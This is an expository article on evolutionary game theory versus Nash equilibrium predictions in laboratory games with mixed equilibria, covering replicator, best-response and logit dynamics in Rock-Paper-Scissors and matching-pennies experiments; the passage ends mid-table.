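# Short-run predictions of evolutionary game theory and Nash equilibrium in laboratory games with mixed equilibria

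## Two kinds of prediction for a game with a mixed equilibrium

Game theory studies decisions in which each person's result depends on what others do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In some games, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, the only equilibrium is mixed, meaning players choose among their actions at random with set probabilities. Biologists introduced evolutionary game theory to study contests between animals. It models a population playing the same games and describes how the share using each action changes as more successful actions spread.

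Economists have tested both approaches in laboratory experiments, usually with students who are paid according to the points they score. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) ran one such experiment on Rock-Paper-Scissors and concluded in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* that evolutionary game theory "offers short run predictions, where classic game theory has little to say". By classic game theory they meant calculating the Nash equilibrium and expecting average play to lie near it. They added that the long-run predictions of evolutionary theory either agreed with the classical ones or fitted their data better. The strength of their claim about the short run depends on what a mixed equilibrium leaves unspecified and on what "short run" means.

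### Matching pennies and indifference

Matching pennies is the simplest game whose only equilibrium is mixed. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the mismatcher if the choices agree and loses a point if they differ. The payoff matrix lists the matcher's payoff first in each cell.

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
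| Matcher: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A best reply is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other against the opponent's strategy. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) defines a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game as a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. No pair of fixed actions in matching pennies meets that condition, because the mismatcher gains by switching whenever the actions match, and the matcher gains by switching whenever they differ.

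Suppose the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. The matcher expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. These payoffs are equal only at q = ½. At any other value, one action is strictly better, so the matcher should play it every time, and the mismatcher can exploit that. The same calculation for the mismatcher gives p = ½, where p is the matcher's probability of heads, so the equilibrium is p = q = ½.

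At that point the matcher is indifferent, because heads, tails, and any mixture of them, such as 70% heads and 30% tails, all earn zero on average. The matcher therefore gains nothing by choosing heads with probability exactly one half. That is the equilibrium probability because it keeps the mismatcher indifferent. If a match on heads gave the matcher 3 points, the mismatcher's equilibrium probability of heads would fall to one third, while the matcher's would stay at one half, even though the matcher's own payoff had changed.

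Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, worked out what this means for people who learn by playing. If the matcher believes that q is 0.51 and maximises payoffs exactly, she plays heads every time. If she believes it is 0.49, she plays tails every time. Mixing is optimal only at exactly 0.50, where every mixture is equally good. Something besides payoff maximisation therefore has to bring players to the right probabilities, and Fudenberg and Kreps saw no natural candidate in their basic model. They instead added small random shocks to each player's payoffs, visible only to that player. Each player then always has a strict preference, but the choices look random to an opponent. With these shocks, they proved that learning close to fictitious play, in which each player best replies to beliefs formed from the opponent's past actions, converges to equilibrium in two-by-two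 games with a unique mixed equilibrium. The proof concerns the limit of endless repetition, and it needs an assumption about learning that is not part of the definition of equilibrium.

Classical theory makes one round-by-round prediction. If players already randomise as the equilibrium prescribes, independently each time, play should show no drift and no preferred direction of movement. *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (Xu, Zhou and Wang, 2013) explains that movement around the equilibrium in one direction should cancel movement in the other. The theory makes no such prediction for players who are still moving towards equilibrium.

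### Populations and matching

Evolutionary models track the population state, which is the share of a group playing each action at one moment. The time average is the population state averaged over a period. Xu and colleagues had groups of six play Rock-Paper-Scissors, so there were only 28 possible states, such as three Rock, two Paper and one Scissors. In a large population, the shares can take almost any value.

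A population can be at a mixed equilibrium without any player randomising. If half of the mismatchers always play heads and half always play tails, a matcher who meets one of them at random is equally likely to face heads or tails. The equilibrium probabilities are then the shares of the group that play each action.

Experimenters must also decide who plays whom. In one-population matching, everyone plays within a single group, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. Matching pennies has two roles, so it needs two-population matching, in which members of one group play only members of the other. Under random pairwise matching, each player meets one randomly drawn partner per round. Under mean matching, each player earns the average payoff against the whole group. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, treats random matching and meeting every possible opponent as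 the same game because the expected payoffs are equal, but they are quite different for the people playing. In a single random meeting, the best available action often loses, and the player may learn the wrong lesson. Cason and colleagues chose mean matching to reduce this sampling noise.

One static concept belongs to the evolutionary side. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a strategy that, once common, earns more than any rare alternative that enters. Write u(y, x) for the payoff of strategy y against x. Then x is an ESS if every alternative y meets two conditions:

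- u(y, x) ≤ u(x, x), so that x is a Nash equilibrium
- if u(y, x) = u(x, x), then u(y, y) < u(x, y)

When x mixes all the actions, indifference makes the first condition an equality for every y, so whether x is an ESS depends on the second. In Sandholm's version of the Hawk-Dove game, two hawks get −1 each, two doves get 1 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 while the dove gets 0. If a share h of the population are hawks, a hawk's expected payoff is 2 − 3h and a dove's is 1 − h, which are equal at h = ½. Hawks earn more than doves when h is below one half and less when it is above, so the even mixture is an ESS. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that the idea has little meaning in a two-population game, because newcomers to one population never play against each other.

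### Three rules of adjustment

To predict movement, a theory has to specify how people change their actions. Three rules cover most of the models that economists have compared with laboratory data. In each, xᵢ is the share playing action i, πᵢ is that action's payoff at the current state, and π̄ is the population's average payoff.

The replicator dynamics are

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

An action's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. Sandholm derives this rule from imitation. A player occasionally looks at a randomly chosen member of the population and, if that person is earning more, copies their action with a probability proportional to the difference. An action that nobody uses can never appear, because there is nobody to copy.

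The best response dynamics are

dx/dt = b(x) − x,

where b(x) is the best reply to the current state x. The population moves steadily towards the best reply to itself, because at each moment a small fraction of players reconsider and all of them choose that reply. The path is a straight line until a different action becomes best, and there it turns a corner.

The logit dynamics are

dxᵢ/dt = exp(λπᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λπⱼ) − xᵢ.

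Players who reconsider are more likely to choose better replies but sometimes choose worse ones. The precision λ sets how reliably they choose the better ones. At λ = 0 they pick uniformly at random, and as λ grows the rule approaches best response. With two actions whose payoffs differ by one point, a precision of 1 gives the better action a 73% chance and a precision of 5 gives it more than 99%. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ can be interpreted only alongside the payoff units. The resting point of this rule is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), where the choice probabilities produce expected payoffs that lead players to choose with those same probabilities. A QRE need not be the same as the Nash equilibrium.

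These equations describe very large populations. Sandholm gives the theorem that connects them with finite ones. Over any fixed period, a population stays arbitrarily close to the equation's path with a probability that approaches one as the population grows. The result does not extend to an infinite horizon, because chance can eventually carry a finite population to any state. In this sense the equations are short-run tools, although a group of six or eight students is far from the large-population limit that the theorem assumes.

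### What "short run" can mean

The three possible meanings of the phrase differ in matching pennies played between two populations. Let p and q be the shares of matchers and mismatchers who play heads, starting at p = 0.8 and q = 0.6.

One kind of prediction is the direction in which play first moves from a starting point. At (0.8, 0.6), the share of matchers playing heads is p = 0.8 and the share of mismatchers playing heads is q = 0.6. Matchers earn more from heads because most mismatchers are playing heads, so p rises. Mismatchers earn more from tails because most matchers are playing heads, so q falls. The replicator and best response rules both predict this, as does the logit rule if λ is high enough. Equilibrium analysis predicts only the end point, (0.5, 0.5). A straight line from (0.8, 0.6) to that point would have p falling from the outset, which is the wrong direction for matchers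 who respond to their payoffs.

Another meaning is an oscillation that dies out. Hofbauer and Sigmund measure the distance from equilibrium as |1 − 2p| + |1 − 2q| and show that under best response dynamics it shrinks at a constant percentage rate. Here p climbs until q reaches one half, when p is 0.83 and the matchers reverse. By the time p has come back down to one half, q has fallen to 0.3 and the distance has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4. The state circles inwards, and eventually the evolutionary and classical predictions are the same.

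The remaining meaning is a persistent cycle. Under the replicator dynamics, the state in the same game moves around a closed loop forever, neither converging to the equilibrium nor moving away from it. In some versions of Rock-Paper-Scissors, the best response rule also leads to a permanent cycle. This counts as a short-run prediction, even though the cycle never ends, because it concerns where the population will go next, given where it is now.

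A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, which is often too short to tell an oscillation that is dying out from a cycle that persists. If each turn is 2% smaller than the last, ten turns shrink the oscillation by less than a fifth, and random variation in a small group can easily hide the decline. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010) point out that when choices are visibly not independent from round to round, play may be diverging, still converging, or already as close to equilibrium as it will ever get. In *Testing the TASP*, they avoided having to decide which by comparing two games that have the same equilibrium but for which learning theory predicts very different average behaviour. (TASP, the time average of the Shapley polygon, is the average that learning theory predicts when play cycles and never settles.) Even detecting a cycle takes time. Xu and colleagues needed about 150 rounds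 from each of twelve groups to distinguish rotation from noise.

Timing can also make a cycle persist where continuous-time theory predicts that it will fade. If one matcher and one mismatcher each best reply to the other's previous move, starting from heads and heads, they play heads and tails, then tails and tails, then tails and heads, and then return to heads and heads. The incentives are the same as in the inward spiral, but the step size differs, meaning how much of the adjustment happens before anyone sees the result. Cason and colleagues prove a similar point for a Rock-Paper-Scissors game with a stable equilibrium. They show that the population settles if the step is small but may not if the step exceeds a critical size. A persistent cycle in the laboratory may therefore come from the payoffs or from how the experimenter divides up time.

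### Why an average near equilibrium is weak evidence

In *Testing the TASP*, Cason and colleagues distinguish convergence in time average from convergence in behaviour, following Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*. Convergence in time average requires only that the overall frequencies approach the equilibrium ones, while convergence in behaviour requires that players come to randomise with the equilibrium probabilities. Cason and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which averages one half but involves no randomising. If 1 stands for heads, a matcher who plays this sequence chooses heads with the equilibrium frequency but will lose every round to an opponent who spots the pattern.

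The closed loops of the replicator dynamics show that the two can part company completely. In matching pennies the rule gives

d/dt log[p/(1 − p)] = 4q − 2.

Over one full loop p returns to its starting value, so the left-hand side adds up to zero and the average of q is exactly ½. The same argument gives an average of ½ for p. An experimenter who recorded only these averages would find perfect agreement with Nash equilibrium, even though the population was never at the equilibrium.

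Fudenberg and Kreps give an example using a version of the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people earn something only if they coordinate. Both players use fictitious play and start from the same beliefs. They miscoordinate every round and get nothing, yet their choice frequencies converge to two thirds and one third, exactly the probabilities of the game's mixed equilibrium, which would have paid each of them an average of two thirds of a point per round. Fudenberg and Kreps concede that such perfect correlation is a special case, and that in two-by-two games almost any change to the payoffs removes it in the long run. Even without it, they object to saying that the players have learned a mixed strategy, because players in these models switch from one fixed action to another and almost never mix. They ask instead for convergence of intended behaviour, the probabilities with which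 players mean to choose each action.

Those intentions are hard to observe, since most experiments record actions and not probabilities. Experimenters have to use the order of play to test whether one choice helps to predict the next, and whether the population state cycles more often in one direction than the other. The average alone can mislead even when the equilibrium is unstable and play never settles. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2008), who introduced the TASP, note that in many games the TASP is close enough to Nash equilibrium to look like convergence. In a simple model in Xu and colleagues' paper, six players choose by a logit rule from the payoffs of the previous round. By symmetry, Rock, Paper and Scissors each have a long-run average of exactly one third, whatever the precision. But at any precision above zero, the moves between states do not cancel out, so the group can keep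 circling in one direction.

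## How dynamics predict a path: two Rock-Paper-Scissors games with one equilibrium

Cason and colleagues designed two Rock-Paper-Scissors games with the same Nash equilibrium and the same equilibrium payoff. In game S (for stable), the best response dynamics predict that play will circle the equilibrium in shrinking loops and settle there. In game U_a (for unstable), they predict that play will loop outward from any start near the equilibrium and keep cycling. Calculating the equilibrium does not reveal this difference, which comes from the size of the payoff for a draw relative to the payoffs for a win and a loss.

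### The two payoff matrices

The tables list the points that the player choosing the row earns against an opponent choosing the column.

| Game S | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 36 | 24 | 66 |
| Paper | 96 | 36 | 30 |
| Scissors | 24 | 96 | 36 |

| Game U_a | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60 | 0 | 66 |
| Paper | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| Scissors | 0 | 72 | 60 |

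Suppose a quarter of the population plays Rock, a quarter Paper and half Scissors. The expected payoffs are then:

| | Game S | Game U_a |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 9 + 6 + 33 = 48 | 15 + 0 + 33 = 48 |
| Paper | 24 + 9 + 15 = 48 | 18 + 15 + 15 = 48 |
| Scissors | 6 + 24 + 18 = 48 | 0 + 18 + 30 = 48 |

Nobody gains by switching, so (¼, ¼, ½) is a Nash equilibrium of both games, and neither game has another.

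Subtracting the draw payoff from every entry gives each result's value relative to a draw and does not change which action is better.

| | Draw | Gain from a win with Rock, Paper, Scissors | Cost of a loss with Rock, Paper, Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game S | 36 | 30, 60, 60 | 12, 6, 12 |
| Game U_a | 60 | 6, 12, 12 | 60, 30, 60 |

Stability depends on whether the product of the three gains is larger than the product of the three losses. In S the gains multiply to 108,000 and the losses to 864, and in U_a these values are reversed. The replicator dynamics converge to the equilibrium from any state in which all three actions are in use if the gains have the larger product, and move away from it if the losses do. Hofbauer and Sigmund credit this result to E. C. Zeeman (1980). Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, found that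 the same condition determines stability under the best response dynamics. A quicker test is whether the equilibrium pays more than a draw. It pays 48, which is more than a draw pays in S and less than a draw pays in U_a.

### Why good draws make the equilibrium unstable

Suppose the population starts at equilibrium and ten percentage points of it move to Rock, five from each of the other actions. In game S, Paper then earns 54.3, Rock 47.1 and Scissors 43.8. Players have good reason to leave Rock, which earns much less than Paper and less than it did at equilibrium. In game U_a, Rock and Paper both earn 50.7 and Scissors earns 41.4. Players leave Scissors, but they have as much reason to switch to Rock as to Paper, because drawing with a Rock player pays nearly as much as beating one. The excess of Rock therefore grows before Paper overtakes it. Cason and colleagues write that draws that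 are almost as good as wins push the population towards the corners of the state space, where most players choose the same action and draws are common.

The same calculation settles whether the equilibrium is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). Let y be an alternative whose probabilities of Rock and Paper exceed the equilibrium ones by r and p, and let x* be the equilibrium. Every y earns 48 against x*, so x* is an ESS only if y earns less against itself than x* earns against y. The difference u(y, y) − u(x*, y) is

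- −6(3r² + 4rp + 9p²) in game S
- 6(9r² + 4rp + 3p²) in game U_a.

Both brackets are positive whenever r and p are not both zero. The equilibrium of S is therefore an ESS, while in U_a every other strategy earns more against itself than the equilibrium strategy earns against it.

The ESS condition is stricter than the product test. If the gains from the three wins are 1, 1 and 20 and every loss costs 2, the product of the gains is 20 and that of the losses is 8, so the replicator dynamics converge, but the equilibrium is not an ESS. For two of the actions, the payoffs from a win and a loss against each other add up to less than the payoffs from two draws, so a strategy that moves a little weight from one of them to the other can invade.

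### Growth and frequency near the equilibrium

To find how fast the loops grow or shrink, let r and p now be the amounts by which the population's shares of Rock and Paper exceed one quarter. The share of Scissors is then ½ − r − p. In game U_a the payoffs become

- Rock: 48 − 6r − 66p
- Paper: 48 + 42r + 30p
- Scissors: 48 − 60r + 12p.

For small r and p the average payoff is approximately 48 − 21r − 3p, so the replicator dynamics become

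dr/dt = ¼(15r − 63p), dp/dt = ¼(63r + 33p).

The same steps for game S give

dr/dt = ¼(−33r − 63p), dp/dt = ¼(63r − 15p).

In a linear system like this one, the real part of an eigenvalue is the rate at which deviations grow, and the imaginary part is the speed at which they rotate. For U_a the eigenvalues solve k² − 12k + 279 = 0, so k = 6 ± 9√3 i. For S the equation is k² + 12k + 279 = 0, so k = −6 ± 9√3 i.

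Deviations therefore grow like e^(6t) in U_a and shrink like e^(−6t) in S. A full turn takes 2π/(9√3), or about 0.40 units of time, in both games. Over that turn, a small deviation grows by a factor of about 11 in U_a and shrinks by the same factor in S. Rescaling the payoffs changes the length of a time unit but not the factor of 11.

The direction of rotation is also the same in both games. If Rock is above its equilibrium share and Paper is at its equilibrium share, dp/dt is positive, so Paper increases. On a graph with Rock on the horizontal axis and Paper on the vertical axis, the population moves counter-clockwise. Cason and colleagues included a third game, U_b, which is U_a with the first two actions relabelled. Its predicted rotation is clockwise. They offered equal frequency only as a conjecture for players who make errors, because the calculation is a linear approximation near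 the equilibrium.

### The Shapley triangle and its time average

The linear calculation describes only small deviations. For larger ones, the best response dynamics are easier to follow than the replicator dynamics because their paths consist of straight lines.

Suppose Paper is the best reply. As more players choose Paper, Paper players meet each other more often, so Paper's payoff moves towards the draw payoff. The gap between the two payoffs shrinks like e^(−t). When Scissors becomes the best reply, its payoff starts from the level Paper had just reached, so the gap keeps shrinking at the same rate. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, used this property to prove that, in Rock-Paper-Scissors and similar games with more actions, the population approaches a cycle whenever a fully mixed equilibrium gives a lower payoff than a draw.

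In game S a draw pays 36, while the best available payoff is at least 48 and equals 48 only at the equilibrium. If everyone starts by playing Rock, Paper earns 96, which is 60 more than a draw. Each player revises once per unit of time on average. The population reaches the equilibrium when the gap between the best available payoff and a draw has shrunk to 12, at time ln 5, or about 1.6. Before then it makes infinitely many turns, each shorter than the last.

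In game U_a a draw pays 60. Near the equilibrium the best available payoff is close to 48, which is below 60, so it rises and the population moves outwards. If everyone starts by playing Rock, the best available payoff is 72, which is above 60, so it falls and the population moves inwards. Both paths end on the triangle of states where the best available payoff is 60. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer named this triangle after Lloyd Shapley, who published the first example of learning that never reaches equilibrium.

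At each corner of the triangle, two actions earn exactly 60. At the first corner, they are Rock and Paper. Rock earns 60 when its gains from Scissors offset its losses to Paper, which requires ten times as much Scissors as Paper. Paper earns 60 when there is 2.5 times as much Rock as Scissors. The shares are therefore 25/36 Rock, 1/36 Paper and 10/36 Scissors. The same method gives the other two corners.

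| Corner | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Actions that earn 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.694 | 0.028 | 0.278 | Rock and Paper |
| A₂ | 0.156 | 0.781 | 0.063 | Paper and Scissors |
| A₃ | 0.018 | 0.089 | 0.893 | Scissors and Rock |

Between A₁ and A₂, every player who revises chooses Paper, so the share not playing Paper shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). It falls from 35/36 to 7/32, a factor of 4.44, which takes ln 4.44 = 1.49 units of time. The same calculation applies to the other two sides.

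| Side | Best reply | Factor by which the other two shares shrink | Time | Fraction of the lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ to A₂ | Paper | 4.44 | 1.49 | 0.31 |
| A₂ to A₃ | Scissors | 8.75 | 2.17 | 0.45 |
| A₃ to A₁ | Rock | 3.21 | 1.17 | 0.24 |

The fractions in the last column are the TASP, the time average of the Shapley polygon. Over one lap the population returns to where it started, so dx/dt = b(x) − x averages zero. The average population state therefore equals the average best reply, which is the fraction of time each action is best. In the order Rock, Paper, Scissors, the TASP is (0.24, 0.31, 0.45) and the Nash equilibrium is (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). To distinguish them, an experimenter has to detect about six percentage points more Paper and five percentage points less Scissors than in the Nash equilibrium.

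Payoffs are another test. Averaged over the triangle, the population earns about 51.1 points, compared with 48 at equilibrium. A player who always played the current best reply would earn 60, but the average is lower because most of the population is still playing actions that used to be best. In Benaïm and colleagues' model, beliefs follow the triangle and everyone acts on the same beliefs at once, so the average payoff is close to that of a draw, which would be 60 in U_a.

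Their model also shows that the TASP depends on how players weight past rounds. In classical fictitious play, players give every past round equal weight. Their beliefs move more and more slowly around the triangle, so they play ever longer runs of Rock, Paper and Scissors, and the time average of play never converges. If players instead give recent rounds more weight, beliefs circle at a steady speed and average play converges. It comes close to the TASP when memory is long and errors are small. At the opposite extreme, players who remember only the previous round play Paper, Scissors, Rock in turn and choose each a third of the time. Benaïm and colleagues concede that experimental estimates of memory and error are far from the limiting values in their theorem, but they argue that the same objection applies to Nash equilibrium as an outcome of learning.

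### Where the replicator dynamics lead instead

The replicator dynamics have no triangular cycle in U_a. From every starting point with all three actions in use, except the equilibrium itself, the population spirals out towards the boundary. It then passes close to all-Rock, all-Paper and all-Scissors in turn, staying near each one longer than the last.

The payoffs determine how much longer each stay lasts than the one before. While almost everyone plays Rock, the share of Scissors shrinks at a rate of 60. Once almost everyone plays Paper, it grows at a rate of only 12, so the stay near Paper lasts about five times as long as the stay near Rock. The stay near Scissors is ten times as long as the one near Paper, and the next stay near Rock is two and a half times as long as the one near Scissors, so each lap takes about 125 times as long as the one before. In a real group, everyone would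 soon stop playing one of the actions, and under pure imitation nobody could bring it back.

With laps of this kind, the time average cannot settle either. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer proved, for Rock-Paper-Scissors and two other games, that the time average under the replicator dynamics goes round the Shapley triangle, the same path that the population follows under the best response dynamics. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009) gave a rigorous version of this connection in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*. The two rules still predict very different behavior in an experiment, because the population's cycle is the widest possible under the replicator dynamics but narrower, and of a definite size, under the best response dynamics.

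### Errors can stabilise the unstable game

Real players do not always choose the best reply. In the logit dynamics, the precision λ measures how reliably they do. Near the equilibrium, a small change in payoffs shifts the logit choice probabilities by λ times as much as it would change the shares under the replicator dynamics. The rule also pulls the population back through the term −x, which subtracts 1 from every eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are therefore

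λ(6 ± 9√3 i) − 1 in U_a, and λ(−6 ± 9√3 i) − 1 in S.

The real part in U_a is 6λ − 1, so the resting point is unstable only if λ exceeds one sixth, or about 0.17. Cason and colleagues calculated the threshold numerically as 0.18. The values differ slightly because the logit dynamics rest at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), not exactly at the Nash equilibrium. In S the real part is −6λ − 1, which is negative at every precision.

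At a precision of 0.18, someone choosing between two actions whose payoffs differ by ten points picks the better one 86% of the time. If people pick it less often than that, their play should settle down even in U_a, so a laboratory group that fails to cycle there does not by itself refute the evolutionary model.

The predicted cycle is small just above the threshold. Cason and colleagues' numerical work suggests that it widens as λ rises and approaches the Shapley triangle when errors become rare. The logit dynamics can therefore fit cycles of many sizes, so they are more realistic than the exact best response rule but also harder to refute. An independent estimate of λ would sharpen the prediction of the cycle's size.

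### Large steps can destabilise the stable game

All of these calculations assume that the population moves smoothly. If people revise in rounds, a fraction s of the adjustment happens at once and the next state is

x(next) = (1 − s)x + s × (logit response to x).

The step size s is the share of players who revise multiplied by how far each moves. It equals 0.3 if 30% of players switch completely or if all players move 30% of the way. A deviation from the resting point now shrinks only if the absolute value of 1 + s(λk − 1) is below one, where k is the eigenvalue found earlier for the replicator dynamics.

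For game S with λ = 0.2, λk − 1 is −2.2 ± 3.12i. The condition becomes

(1 − 2.2s)² + (3.12s)² < 1
1 − 4.4s + 14.56s² < 1
s < 4.4/14.56 ≈ 0.30.

With larger steps the population overshoots. By the time everyone has reacted to an excess of Rock, there is an even larger excess of Paper. More precise players increase the overshoot because they react more strongly to small payoff differences. At λ = 0.5 the same algebra gives a step-size limit of about 0.10, and the limit approaches zero as λ grows.

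Bednarik and Hofbauer (2017) studied the extreme case, exact best replies, in *Discretized best-response dynamics for the rock-paper-scissors game*. They found that, even with small steps, the equilibrium of a stable game repels nearby states, and the population ends up in a ring around it. The ring shrinks as the steps get smaller, so the smooth model still approximates the population's position well, but it wrongly predicts that the population settles at the equilibrium.

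In Cason and colleagues' simulations, the long-run distance from equilibrium in S stayed near zero up to a step size of 0.3 and then rose steadily, but it was always smaller than in U_a. The prediction that play is closer to equilibrium in S than in U_a is therefore more robust than the prediction that play converges in S. They developed the step-size argument after collecting their data, so it explains their results but did not predict them.

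### When evolutionary and equilibrium predictions agree

Game S illustrates a general result reported by Hofbauer and Sigmund: if a game played within one population has an ESS that mixes all the actions, the replicator and best response dynamics both converge to it from any state in which every action is used. The logit dynamics converge to a nearby QRE. In such games, Nash equilibrium and evolutionary theory predict the same long-run behaviour, apart from the effect of errors, and differ only about the path to it.

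Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are on the border between stable and unstable games. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1, the two products are equal and the real part of the eigenvalue is zero. As in matching pennies, the replicator dynamics follow closed loops around the equilibrium, while the best response dynamics converge. The logit dynamics also converge, because the payoffs contribute no growth and the term −1 remains. All three rules imply average play at or close to the equilibrium, but the cycle lasts only under the replicator dynamics.

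If the replicator dynamics start with every action in use and settle at a single point, that point must be a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of the best response dynamics. Under either rule, long-run play can therefore differ from Nash equilibrium only if it does not settle.

### Shapley's example and games that never settle

Shapley showed in 1964 that this can happen. His game has two players with three actions each and a unique Nash equilibrium. Fictitious play moves away from that equilibrium and approaches a cycle through six of the nine combinations of actions. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, economists had until then widely regarded learning as the natural justification for expecting equilibrium play.

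The disagreement can be much larger than the few percentage points between the TASP and Nash equilibrium in U_a. *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012) constructs a six-action game whose only equilibrium mixes the first three actions. From almost every starting point, the best response dynamics approach a Shapley triangle made up of the other three, so in the long run players almost never play the equilibrium actions.

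Other learning rules can also fail to reach equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a theorem that covers any rule that varies continuously with the payoffs and always moves the population towards a better reply to its current state. For each such rule, there are games with a single mixed equilibrium that the population fails to reach from a whole region of starting points. The theorem does not cover some other kinds of learning model. In one by Foster and Young, which Benaïm and colleagues mention, players keep a hypothesis about their opponents until they reject it on the evidence, and then form a new one. With suitable parameters, those players are close to some Nash equilibrium most of the time in any game. A broad class of learning rules therefore predicts cycling, but not all learning rules do.

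Some theorists have responded by defining a solution for games that never settle. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer had already suggested that in Shapley's game the polygon was a better candidate than the unstable equilibrium. Walunj, Singhal and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Cycle*, propose a set of actions for each player that meets three conditions:

- Stability: if the other players stay within their sets, each player has an action inside the set that beats every action outside it.
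- Unrest: whatever combination of actions from the sets is in use, at least one player gains by switching to another action in their set.
- Minimality: no smaller collection of sets meets the other two conditions.

The main example has two firms placing advertising banners along a road of length 1. Each firm earns the length of road from its banner to the next banner, or to the end of the road. A firm does best just beyond its rival, unless the rival is past the halfway point, in which case it does best at the start. The equilibrium cycle consists of all positions from 0 to 0.5, while a mixed Nash equilibrium uses positions up to about 0.63. An experiment could therefore test the two concepts by checking whether firms choose positions between 0.5 and 0.63, which only the Nash equilibrium includes.

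The equilibrium cycle is less useful for S and U_a. When two people play either game, each action is the best reply to another, so the cycle must include all three. It does not distinguish the stable game from the unstable one, or predict how often players choose each action or how widely play swings.

To study which cycles are stable, Biggar and Papadimitriou draw an arrow from one combination of actions to another whenever one player gains by making the switch. Some groups of combinations have arrows leading in but none leading out. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that if such a group forms a single cycle, as in Shapley's game, the cycle is stable whatever the exact payoffs. For other cycles they give a test based on eigenvalues, and they prove that a cycle is stable under the best response dynamics exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamics. The arrows in S and U_a are identical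 and connect all nine combinations, so which game is stable depends on the sizes of the payoffs, as in the product test.

Whether the time average of fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium also depends on the length of the cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou explain that it does when play follows a stable cycle of four combinations. Krishna and Sjöström had proved that the average does not converge for longer cycles in two-player games with a fully mixed equilibrium. Matching pennies has a cycle of four, so fictitious play and Nash equilibrium predict the same long-run average in that game.

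## Matching-pennies games between two populations

Early experiments on games like matching pennies mostly reported averages, which came close to equilibrium. When economists reexamined the round-by-round records, they found that choices depended on earlier rounds. Testing whether this dependence amounted to rotation required much larger datasets.

### O'Neill's card game

Barry O'Neill ran the best-known early test in 1987. Each player holds an Ace, a two, a three and a Joker, and shows one card per round. Player A wins if both players show Jokers, or if they show different cards and neither is a Joker. Otherwise player B wins. Every round ends in a win or a loss, so attitudes to risk do not affect which card is best.

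Suppose B shows the Joker with probability q and divides the rest equally among the number cards. A's Joker then wins with probability q, and each of A's number cards wins with probability ⅔(1 − q). These probabilities are equal at q = 0.4, and the same calculation for B also gives 0.4. In equilibrium, each player therefore shows the Joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time, and A wins 40% of the rounds. Economists often call this the minimax prediction, because in a zero-sum game the equilibrium strategy also minimizes the most an opponent can expect to win.

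O'Neill's players each faced a fixed opponent and made 5,250 decisions in total, and he read the results as support for minimax. *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* (Brown and Rosenthal, 1990) re-examined these decisions and found less support. Choices were strongly correlated from round to round, and several players' choices depended on their opponents' past moves. Brown and Rosenthal inferred that the players did not expect their opponents to follow minimax. Play came no closer to minimax as the players gained experience.

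Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, ran O'Neill's game with 18 pairs of individuals and 18 pairs of two-person teams. He used colours instead of cards because O'Neill's players had favoured the Ace. Over the 132 rounds that Okano analysed, each of the 16 action combinations occurred within about two percentage points of its predicted frequency. In equilibrium the four actions should win equally often, but among individuals they did not. *Nash at Wimbledon*, a study of professional tennis serves, applies a newer test to O'Neill's original data and also firmly rejects equal winning rates.

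If a player's actions win at different rates, the player could have won more often. If B shows each of the four cards a quarter of the time, A wins half the rounds with a number card but only a quarter with the Joker. Okano found that more individuals than teams played all four actions equally often. Individuals in the role of B also tended to lose several rounds in a row by repeating the Joker. Teams did not, and their winning rates were equal across actions, but their choices were still serially correlated.

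Serial correlation alone is weak evidence for evolutionary theory. Okano cites psychological research in which people who try to produce random sequences alternate too often and leave out long runs. This habit makes a player's choices depend on her own earlier ones even if she doesn't respond to payoffs. Brown and Rosenthal found that choices depended on opponents' moves, which is closer to what adjustment rules predict, but the dependence was significant only for some players. When players stay in fixed pairs, there is also no population state to track around an equilibrium.

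### Deriving the direction of rotation

Daniel Friedman's experiments in the 1990s used two populations, which makes rotation visible on a graph. *Equilibrium Convergence in Normal Form Games* (Bouchez and Friedman, 2000) gives the payoffs of one of his games, Buyer-Seller. The first number in each cell is the group 1 member's payoff.

| | Group 2: A | Group 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1: A | 2, 2 | 0, −1 |
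| Group 1: B | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |

Let p be the share of group 1 playing A and q the share of group 2 playing A. A member of group 1 expects a payoff of 2q from A and 4q − 1 from B, so A is better when q is below one half. A member of group 2 expects 3 − p from A and 4 − 5p from B, so A is better when p is above one quarter. The only equilibrium is p = ¼, q = ½.

A vertical line at p = ¼ and a horizontal line at q = ½ divide the square of possible states into four regions. In each region, one pair of actions is best.

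| Region | Best for group 1 | Best for group 2 | Movement |
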